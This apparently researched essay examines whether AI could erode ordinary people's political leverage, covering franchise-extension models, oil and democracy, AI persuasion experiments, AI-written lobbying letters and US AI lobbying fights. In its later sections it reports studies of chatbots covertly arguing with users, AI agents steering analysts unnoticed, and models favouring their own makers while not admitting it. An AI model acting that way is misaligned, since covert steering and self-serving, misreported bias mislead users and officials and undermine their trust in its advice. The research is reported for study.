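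This order is based on a guess about which tasks AI will master first, and it will vary by country. In a country with weak unions and heavy surveillance, the threat of revolt might disappear first.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, Britain's wealthy rulers gave the vote to poorer people, who could then use it to tax the wealthy. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rulers did this to prevent a revolution. Handing out money would have cost them less, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the threat of revolution had passed.

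In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. Each year, the poor are organised enough to revolt with probability *q*. If they are not, the elite gives them nothing. If they are, the elite can either extend the vote or keep power and pay a transfer, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If the poor get the vote, they set taxes every year from then on.

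Suppose a poor person earns 50 a year, the highest workable tax would leave them 20 better off, and a revolution would give them 60. The poor prefer revolution to the status quo, but they prefer democracy, which gives them 70, to revolution. The elite would like to pay the 20 only in years when the poor are dangerous. If people value next year's income at a fraction β of this year's, the elite's offer is worth the same as a steady income of

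*y* + *T*(1 − β + β*q*)

where *y* is the poor person's earnings and *T* is the transfer. With β = 0.9, this comes to 52 + 18*q*, which reaches 60 when *q* is about 0.44. If the poor can threaten revolt in more than 44% of years, they can count on regular transfers, and the elite keeps power. If the threat is rarer, they know that the transfers will mostly stop, and only the vote will prevent a revolution.

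Oddly, this means that a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France, where unions were weak, extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction. The exact cut-off is therefore less certain than the reasoning about promises.

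British history fits that reasoning fairly well. When Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced the reform of 1832, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote again, but most of the House of Commons saw no need for it. The Commons agreed to an extension in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product that year to about 19% by 1927.

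Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other factors, such as changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class, probably all helped, especially in winning the vote for women. Women's suffrage may therefore be a partial exception to the premise that people need leverage to win safeguards, at least if leverage means the threat of revolution.

### If the threat disappears

In the simplest version of the closing-window argument, AI surveillance reduces *q* to zero before the poor have the vote. The elite then pays no transfers and never shares power, and each poor person earns 50 a year instead of 70.

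If the threat of revolt disappears after the poor have won the vote, they keep their 70, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed, but their own account of France includes a counterexample. Universal male suffrage arrived after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. In the numerical example, if the elite is a tenth of the population and the average income is 100, democracy costs each member of the elite 180 a year. An elite that no longer feared revolt would therefore have a strong reason to take the vote back. The model supports acting early only on the assumption that safeguards last.

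In the model, if the poor know that this year's threat is their last, transfers are worth only 52 to them, so they will accept nothing less than the vote. The same commitment problem gives people reason to ask for ownership rather than promised payments. But Acemoglu and Robinson leave out repression and treat the poor as a single player that has no trouble organising. A real elite that expected to have robot soldiers in a year might promise reform and then stall.

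### The intelligence curse

In Drago and Laine's account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work, money spent on training and educating people might no longer bring a return. They call the resulting loss of incentive the intelligence curse. For example, parents may still want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

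Drago and Laine take the idea from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad governments. Many of these countries are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse has begun when the revenue of rich countries starts to look like this, with AI in place of oil.

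They expect AI to weaken citizens' bargaining power more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its army, its ministries and most of its economy. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Neither limit would apply to AI that could do every job. The proposed remedies, which include spreading AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions, aim to keep people useful to those in power and able to restrain them.

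Some rentier states provide for their people, while others neglect them. Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of a little over $8,000 a person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers pay for welfare when they fear rebellion, as Oman's rulers did in the 1960s and 1970s. This matches Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite under frequent threat pays transfers and keeps power.

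Omanis did well because they posed a threat to the state, even though it did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI. A ruler can stop paying once the threat has passed, and surveillance and armed drones could end it sooner.

### What oil did to democracy

The best evidence on whether governments become less democratic when they need their citizens less comes from research on oil. Ross compared democracy scores, from 0 to 10, for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 with fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, past democracy and OECD membership. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. A $10 billion-a-year oil field would lower the score of a country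 of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income were $800 a person, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross found no such harm from exports of food and other crops. Farming employs many people and gives the government little direct income, while oil employs few and gives it a lot. This comparison is about as close as the data come to testing whether being needed protects people, but it cannot separate the effect of needing few workers from the effect of the government's large direct income.

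Ross also tested how oil might weaken democracy. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. These crude tests give some support to Mowshowitz's view that taxes are not the main source of citizens' leverage.

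A bigger problem is that the effect of oil is no longer statistically significant when the analysis compares each country only with itself over time, as Ross reports in a footnote. Other differences between countries may therefore explain the result. Saudi Arabia, for instance, might have remained a monarchy without oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and they judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited or come to no harm.

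Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran this analysis with the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Hardly any country produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then took over the oil companies' assets, and these takeovers peaked between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the largest producers. Andersen and Ross add that Haber and Menaldo could not tell whether oil had harmed the 53 states without comparing them to states without oil.

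A reanalysis by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, which filled in missing data statistically, also found a negative effect after the nationalisations. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because communism collapsed in the same period and many oil states are in one region. Andersen and Ross allow for worldwide trends and fixed differences between countries, but a wave of democracy that missed the Gulf for reasons other than oil would produce much the same pattern.

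Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI because it seems to have held back democracy once governments controlled the money, while AI profits currently go to private companies. AI might therefore have the same effect only when governments tax or own it on a large scale. Public ownership of AI companies, which Senator Sanders proposes as a way to share the wealth, could then make the government less dependent on its citizens. Keeping the profits private would avoid that danger but give the companies more to spend on politics.

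Oil also seems to harm people's political rights more than their living standards. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major discoveries since 1950 in countries not previously rich in resources. Incomes and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions suffered. If AI has similar effects, people could become richer and healthier while losing their say in government. That loss would be harder to campaign against than the poverty Drago and Laine fear.

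### Whether Norway supports putting institutions first

Norway found oil in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable democracy. It already had honest officials, working courts and a press that monitored the government. Oil now provides about 30% of state revenue, and the country's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Ross saw no discernible damage to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

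Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for the same pattern in 12 countries. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no oil shock. In most cases, democracy declined in the long run, but it did not decline in countries that were already highly democratic. This supports having good institutions before the money arrives, though 12 countries is a small sample.

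Norway's example is weaker support for rushing to pass particular laws. Norway set up its oil fund in 1990, about two decades after the discovery. A healthy democracy was able to write the safeguard after it understood the problem, which counts against the strong version of the closing-window argument. A law passed in a hurry also could not have provided Norway's decades of experience with elections and honest administration. Today's rich democracies already have much of that experience, but they may not be able to take it for granted. Drago and Laine point out that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

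Oil and gas also never made Norway's government as independent of its citizens as AI might. The state still got about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and people still did the work, staffed the ministries and served in the army. Norway is evidence that a strong democracy can survive large oil and gas revenues, but no country has yet shown that one can survive when the government hardly needs its citizens.

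### What the falling labour share does and doesn't prove

If AI were making workers less necessary, one might expect their share of national income to fall. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and that share has been declining since around 1970, long before modern AI.

Other measures give different levels. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of around 60% of US output, which had stayed fairly steady for over a century. Much of the gap arises because the higher figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure also includes the self-employed, but covers only businesses outside farming.

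Labour's share of national income can fall while total pay rises. If national income grows from 100 to 120 and labour's share drops from 52% to 50%, total pay rises from 52 to 60. Gross income also includes the money companies need to replace old equipment. Computers go out of date much faster than buildings, so a boom in data centres can lower labour's share of gross income without making anyone richer.

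More importantly, leverage depends on what would stop if workers went on strike. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income but can ground a country's flights. The labour share could also hold steady while leverage fell, if companies kept paying good wages but had AI ready to cover for strikers, or if a few AI engineers earned what thousands of clerks used to. A falling labour share is therefore only weak evidence that workers are losing bargaining power.

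### Voters whom nobody needs

One objection is that people will still be able to vote, whether or not anyone needs them. Pensioners, for example, do well in many democracies. Yet most don't work, so they can't strike, and they would be little use to an army. Since 2011, British governments have mostly kept to a "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Pensioners are numerous and turn out to vote, and how well they do is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments neglect anyone they don't need.

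But pensioners have allies that people in an automated economy might lack. Workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. They also run the ministries, can strike and pay taxes, so a government that cancelled pensions would have to deal with their opposition too. Their taxes help fund pensions. If almost everyone lived on state payments, most of the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who would be few, rich and unlikely to need the payments.

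Unemployed people can vote, just as pensioners can, but most American states pay them benefits for at most 26 weeks, whereas a Social Security pension lasts for life. This is partly because legislators want to push people back into work, which would make little sense if there were no jobs. The unemployed are also a small group today, and most of them hope to find work soon. If AI put most people permanently out of work, they would be a majority with a common interest and plenty of time for politics. Their votes might then protect them, as long as officials and soldiers, or the machines that had replaced them, still carried out the voters' decisions.

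## What AI adds to lobbying, persuasion and advice to governments

An AI company that gets rich can hire lobbyists and pay for advertising, as oil and railway companies did before it. Older models of economic power already cover that kind of influence. AI gives its owners a new kind of power only if it brings them influence that an equally rich rival without it couldn't buy. That influence could come from chatbots that argue with voters, software that does a lobbyist's work, or AI systems that advise officials.

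### How persuasive AI is in experiments

AI now beats skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

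The AI models moved opinion more than any group of people did. The table shows each group's effect, in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Extra shift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
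| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had a good opportunity to win. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, coaching let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

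AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from speed. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

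In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

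### What a company could do with its users

An AI company that wanted to turn its users against a safeguard could have its chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations, or openly invite users to discuss the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both approaches in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

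Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. These points measure how many people changed sides, so they aren't comparable with points on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale.

If the company has 100 million users, covert argument would win over about a million of them. The company could openly win over the same number if 4.8 million users agreed to a conversation. The covert method doesn't require users to agree, but it risks a scandal for a small gain. It might also do worse on AI policy than on the economy, because it only works when users raise the subject.

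People can decline open persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments pay people to receive the message, which campaigns usually can't do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some campaigns in the 2026 American midterms tried AI texting. One campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to the blogger Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Even if every reply had led to a conversation that shifted opinion by 21 points, opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by less than 0.4 points.

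Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has so far failed outside the laboratory, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably right. Part of Tadepalli's evidence is that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because so many other things moved voters that an effect of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. The low reply rate to unsolicited texts is more convincing, but people open a chatbot by choice, often every day, so an AI company would start with far better access than a campaign has.

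It could also mobilise users who already agree with it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the debating experiments, found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as opinion. Companies have tried mobilising users without AI. In 2015, Uber added a feature to its New York app showing the long waits it predicted if the mayor, Bill de Blasio, capped its growth. The city dropped the cap within days, though it enacted one three years later. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill to force its sale. Their calls jammed the lines, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. Several members took the calls as proof of the influence they were worried about.

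Persuasion is more useful for blocking a law than for keeping one because its effects fade. An opponent needs public doubt only for the few weeks around a vote, while supporters of a safeguard need people to care about it for decades.

### Letters, comments and amendments

Much of a lobbyist's work is reading and writing, which AI can do cheaply. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay asked an early OpenAI model whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for answering "no" to every question. Current models are far more capable, so a company can now afford to check every bill in every state legislature.

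A company can also have AI draft amendments. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have predicted that AI could search for small changes to a bill that would be worth a lot to one company and that nobody else would notice. For example, if a safeguard requires a human official to approve certain decisions, adding "where practicable" would let an agency drop the requirement whenever approval slowed it down, and few voters would hear about it. The company would still need a friendly legislator to get the amendment into the bill.

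AI-written letters in citizens' names are better documented. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's. The similar rates suggest that most offices couldn't tell the difference or didn't try, though they don't show whether the emails affected any votes. In 2019, a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 AI-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers whom Weiss asked to pick them out did no better than chance.

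In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The Los Angeles Times later found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written the comments. Nobody has shown that the comments changed the result or established how many were false.

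Campaigns on AI policy have used fake supporters too. Tadepalli cites an investigation in which the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

People faked public support for policy positions long before AI. Utility companies were behind forged telegrams to Congress in 1935, and in 2017 the American broadband industry funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments against internet regulation. A college student used simple software to submit 7.7 million fake comments on the other side. AI mainly makes such campaigns much harder to detect, because it can word each letter differently instead of producing identical copies that investigators can spot.

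### Whether cheap lobbying helps citizens as much as companies

On cost alone, citizens' groups should gain more from AI than large companies. A large company already employs people to follow legislation, so AI saves it some salaries, while a tenants' association that could never afford such staff gets the service for the first time. AI also weakens Olson's free-rider problem by making letters quicker to write. Someone with $50 at stake won't spend an evening writing to a senator, but might approve a letter that AI drafts in a minute.

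When a letter took an hour to write, legislators could infer that its author probably cared about the issue. A letter that was generated in seconds, or that has no author, shows very little. Suppose an office gets 500 real letters in favour of a safeguard and a campaign sends 9,500 generated ones against it. Only 1 in 20 of the letters is real. A sensible office will stop counting letters, so the 500 people who wrote real ones will lose their influence too.

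If AI-written letters make public opinion too hard to read, anyone who wants to block a law benefits, because uncertainty favours leaving things as they are. They don't need to convince legislators that the public is on their side. Influence would also shift towards whatever AI can't fake. Some of these things favour companies, such as a long relationship with a committee chair or a threat to move jobs. But citizens can still turn up in person, and a crowded public meeting may count for more once legislators stop trusting the letters they receive.

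Agencies can partly defend themselves by checking identities and using AI to read comments. In 2025, the British government used its Consult tool to sort responses to a Scottish consultation. A harder problem is that American agencies must answer every significant point commenters raise or risk losing in court. A company could use AI to produce thousands of distinct technical objections, each needing an answer. This could delay a safeguard for years without deceiving anyone, though there are no documented cases so far.

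### Officials who take advice from AI

Officials already use AI to draft laws and think about policy. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters, not knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, according to records New Scientist obtained in 2025. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department regulates self-driving cars, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which operates them. A government would rarely let a lobbyist for a regulated company write the first draft of every rule, though the shared ownership doesn't show that Gemini's drafts would favour Waymo.

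The nearest evidence on how much influence an AI adviser would have comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at or funded by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue or end a programme. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible answers, and the researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would lean towards.

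The specialists followed the agent's lean on method 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. When the agent leaned towards a particular recommendation, the effect was smaller, about 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. So an adviser may have more influence when it suggests how to study a question than when it argues for an answer.

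Most of the specialists didn't notice the agent's influence, or at least didn't say so. More than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. That would make it hard for a legislature to find out afterwards how much an AI system had shaped a decision.

These analysts were working alone on an exercise, whereas a ministry has colleagues, lawyers and opponents to catch a bad recommendation, although they may all be using the same AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) predicts that representatives will end up ratifying recommendations they can't understand, and simulates a loss of human capacity that becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years. The dates depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are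 weak evidence about real governments.

### Whose interests the advice serves

An AI adviser's influence helps the company that made it only if the advice favours that company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked for comments in 25 different ways, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models graded how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper tested whether each company's models were more favourable about that company than about the others, and more favourable about it than other companies' models were when given the same stories.

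Finke and Casper scored the difference on a scale from 0, meaning no loyalty, to 1, meaning total loyalty. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all statistically significant. They found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased, though newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

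The result for Meta may be incomplete because all three Meta models in the test were open models, which anyone can download, not Meta's public chatbot. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared that chatbot with the open version of the same model, Llama 4. On sensitive questions about Meta, only the chatbot's answers differed clearly from those of other companies' models. This suggests that something Meta added to the product, such as instructions or filters, caused the difference. However, the test in *Relative Bias* detects unusual or evasive answers, which aren't necessarily favourable to Meta.

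Bias can also affect forecasts that users cannot check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely an AI investment bubble was to burst, and mentioned a company the user might invest in. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Many of the effects were small, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which makes Claude look worse by comparison.

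These experiments touch on AI policy but don't quite test it. In one prompt, Finke and Casper asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. In one example, a DeepSeek model's answer was no, and it added that OpenAI also faced lawsuits. A better test would be to ask each chatbot about a bill restricting its maker and a similar bill restricting another industry. This would cost little, and legislators would have good reason to want the results.

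### Influence that nobody directs

A biased answer doesn't prove that a company intended the bias. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or that the bias may be accidental, for instance the result of training on text by enthusiastic employees. A third possibility is that a model learned to protect its maker without anyone teaching it to. Their data can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

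In at least one confirmed case, someone deliberately tilted a chatbot's political answers. xAI's head of engineering admitted that Grok's instructions had included a line to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and he blamed a single employee. The case shows that tilting a chatbot's answers takes little work and that a crude change can be discovered quickly.

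Researchers have also observed AI influencing people without any sign that its owner planned it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI shifted people's opinions even when nobody had instructed it to persuade. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models favour AI. They usually ranked AI first when they included it in lists of investments, careers or fields of study, and changing a job title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. A minister who asked such a model which industry to support might get the same answer an AI lobbyist would give.

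Disclosure rules for lobbyists would not cover this kind of influence, because there is no client to disclose. The influence may also be easier to correct, since companies have less reason to defend a bias they never wanted.

*The Digital Gorilla* treats AI systems as political actors because of their effects on society, whether or not they have aims of their own. The evidence on opinions and advice gives this some support. The stronger claim, that AI systems will pursue political goals and resist laws that limit them, still rests on argument rather than evidence. A model that plays down its maker's scandals might be pursuing political goals in a small way, but it might equally be copying its training data.

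### What would turn equal access into a lasting advantage

As long as both sides of a dispute can rent the same AI, much of its effect on their relative power could cancel out. An AI company might gain a lasting advantage by keeping its best models to itself. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's the least. Training can widen the gap. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that models trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training. A company could keep such a model private, but a better argument is of little use to someone who can't get people to listen, so the model would matter most to a company that also controls how people get their information.

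Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to AI, its makers can decide which positions it will argue for. A company that runs a popular chatbot could let it help with most political letters but refuse those that support a particular safeguard. People may also give more weight to an assistant that has served them well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants with a record of being helpful were more persuasive than unhelpful ones, but only when users got feedback on whether the advice had been right.

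Competition limits this control when a bias serves one company. A user who suspects that Grok is biased towards xAI can compare its answers with Gemini's. But a tax on AI profits or a limit on what AI systems may own would hurt every AI company, so all their chatbots might share the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it. Open models that people can run themselves would help, provided they don't share the general bias towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found.

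User data seems less valuable for persuasion than many people assume. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals works much better than sending everyone the same message. Data may be more useful for mobilising people, because a company could use it to find users who already agree with it and live in a key legislator's district.

The most valuable data may be a record of which arguments changed people's minds. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the debating experiments, doesn't let researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could help train more persuasive models. A company with a popular chatbot could collect far more of this data by asking users for their views before and after a conversation. A citizens' group could rent the same model but wouldn't have comparable data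 to train it on.

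## The AI industry's political campaigns in the United States, 2023 to 2026

AI companies barely took part in American politics at the start of 2023. By the end of 2026 they had paid hundreds of lobbyists, fought over state laws in California and New York, and helped fund a midterm campaign costing tens of millions of dollars. These four years are an early test of the closing-window argument. If AI-empowered actors are gaining power relative to citizens, they should spend more on politics each year and block more of the laws they oppose. Their spending rose, but they did not become more successful at blocking laws.

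These campaigns are an imperfect test of whether AI-empowered actors can block safeguards for human influence. Most of the fights were over product safety rules, and companies would probably fight harder against a structural safeguard that threatened their profits or ownership. AI also hadn't replaced most workers by 2026, so citizens still had nearly all of their usual leverage.

### Spending on lobbyists

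Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table shows the totals, in millions of dollars, for two AI developers and for Meta, which was already one of the biggest spenders in Washington.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 6.0 |

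OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about twelve times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. Anthropic then spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $4.9 million in 2025, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts at seven times its 2024 total. Spending grew much more slowly across the technology industry. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier.

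POGO's and Issue One's counts both show a steep rise in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but their totals differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms to the companies' own reported totals, which can count some money twice.

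Other industries also lobbied on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Clients paid lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Some of this money didn't go towards fighting regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and safety standards, and the company has favoured stricter rules than most of its rivals. Some of the growth in spending was defensive. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while the company negotiated. A company may hire more lobbyists because it is gaining power or because the government is threatening it, and its disclosure reports would look much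 the same either way.

### The laws in California and New York

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

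The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones in risky settings might be just as dangerous. The bill's opponents had lost in both houses, but to block it they needed only the governor to agree with them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that opponents of change have the same advantage in Congress.

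Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which state assemblyman Alex Bores co-wrote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
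|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

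Wiener's draft of SB 53 would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The remaining provisions in both states mostly required companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company worth a trillion dollars.

SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers. This protection is the closest either law comes to a structural safeguard, because it preserves one of the informal checks on Fisher's list, at least while AI companies have human employees.

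The industry succeeded in stopping a bill in 2024 and failed twice in 2025, but it did well all three times if "blocking" includes removing the provisions that companies most disliked. It isn't clear how much of this was due to lobbying, because both governors had their own reasons to worry about driving a growing industry out of their states.

### The attempts to override state laws

The industry could ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, instead of fighting one state at a time. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general objected, along with many Republican governors. Some had state laws to protect, such as Tennessee's ban on using AI to copy musicians' voices. Senators tried tying the ban on state enforcement to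 broadband funding and then cutting it to five years, but the compromise failed. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the enforcement ban from the bill.

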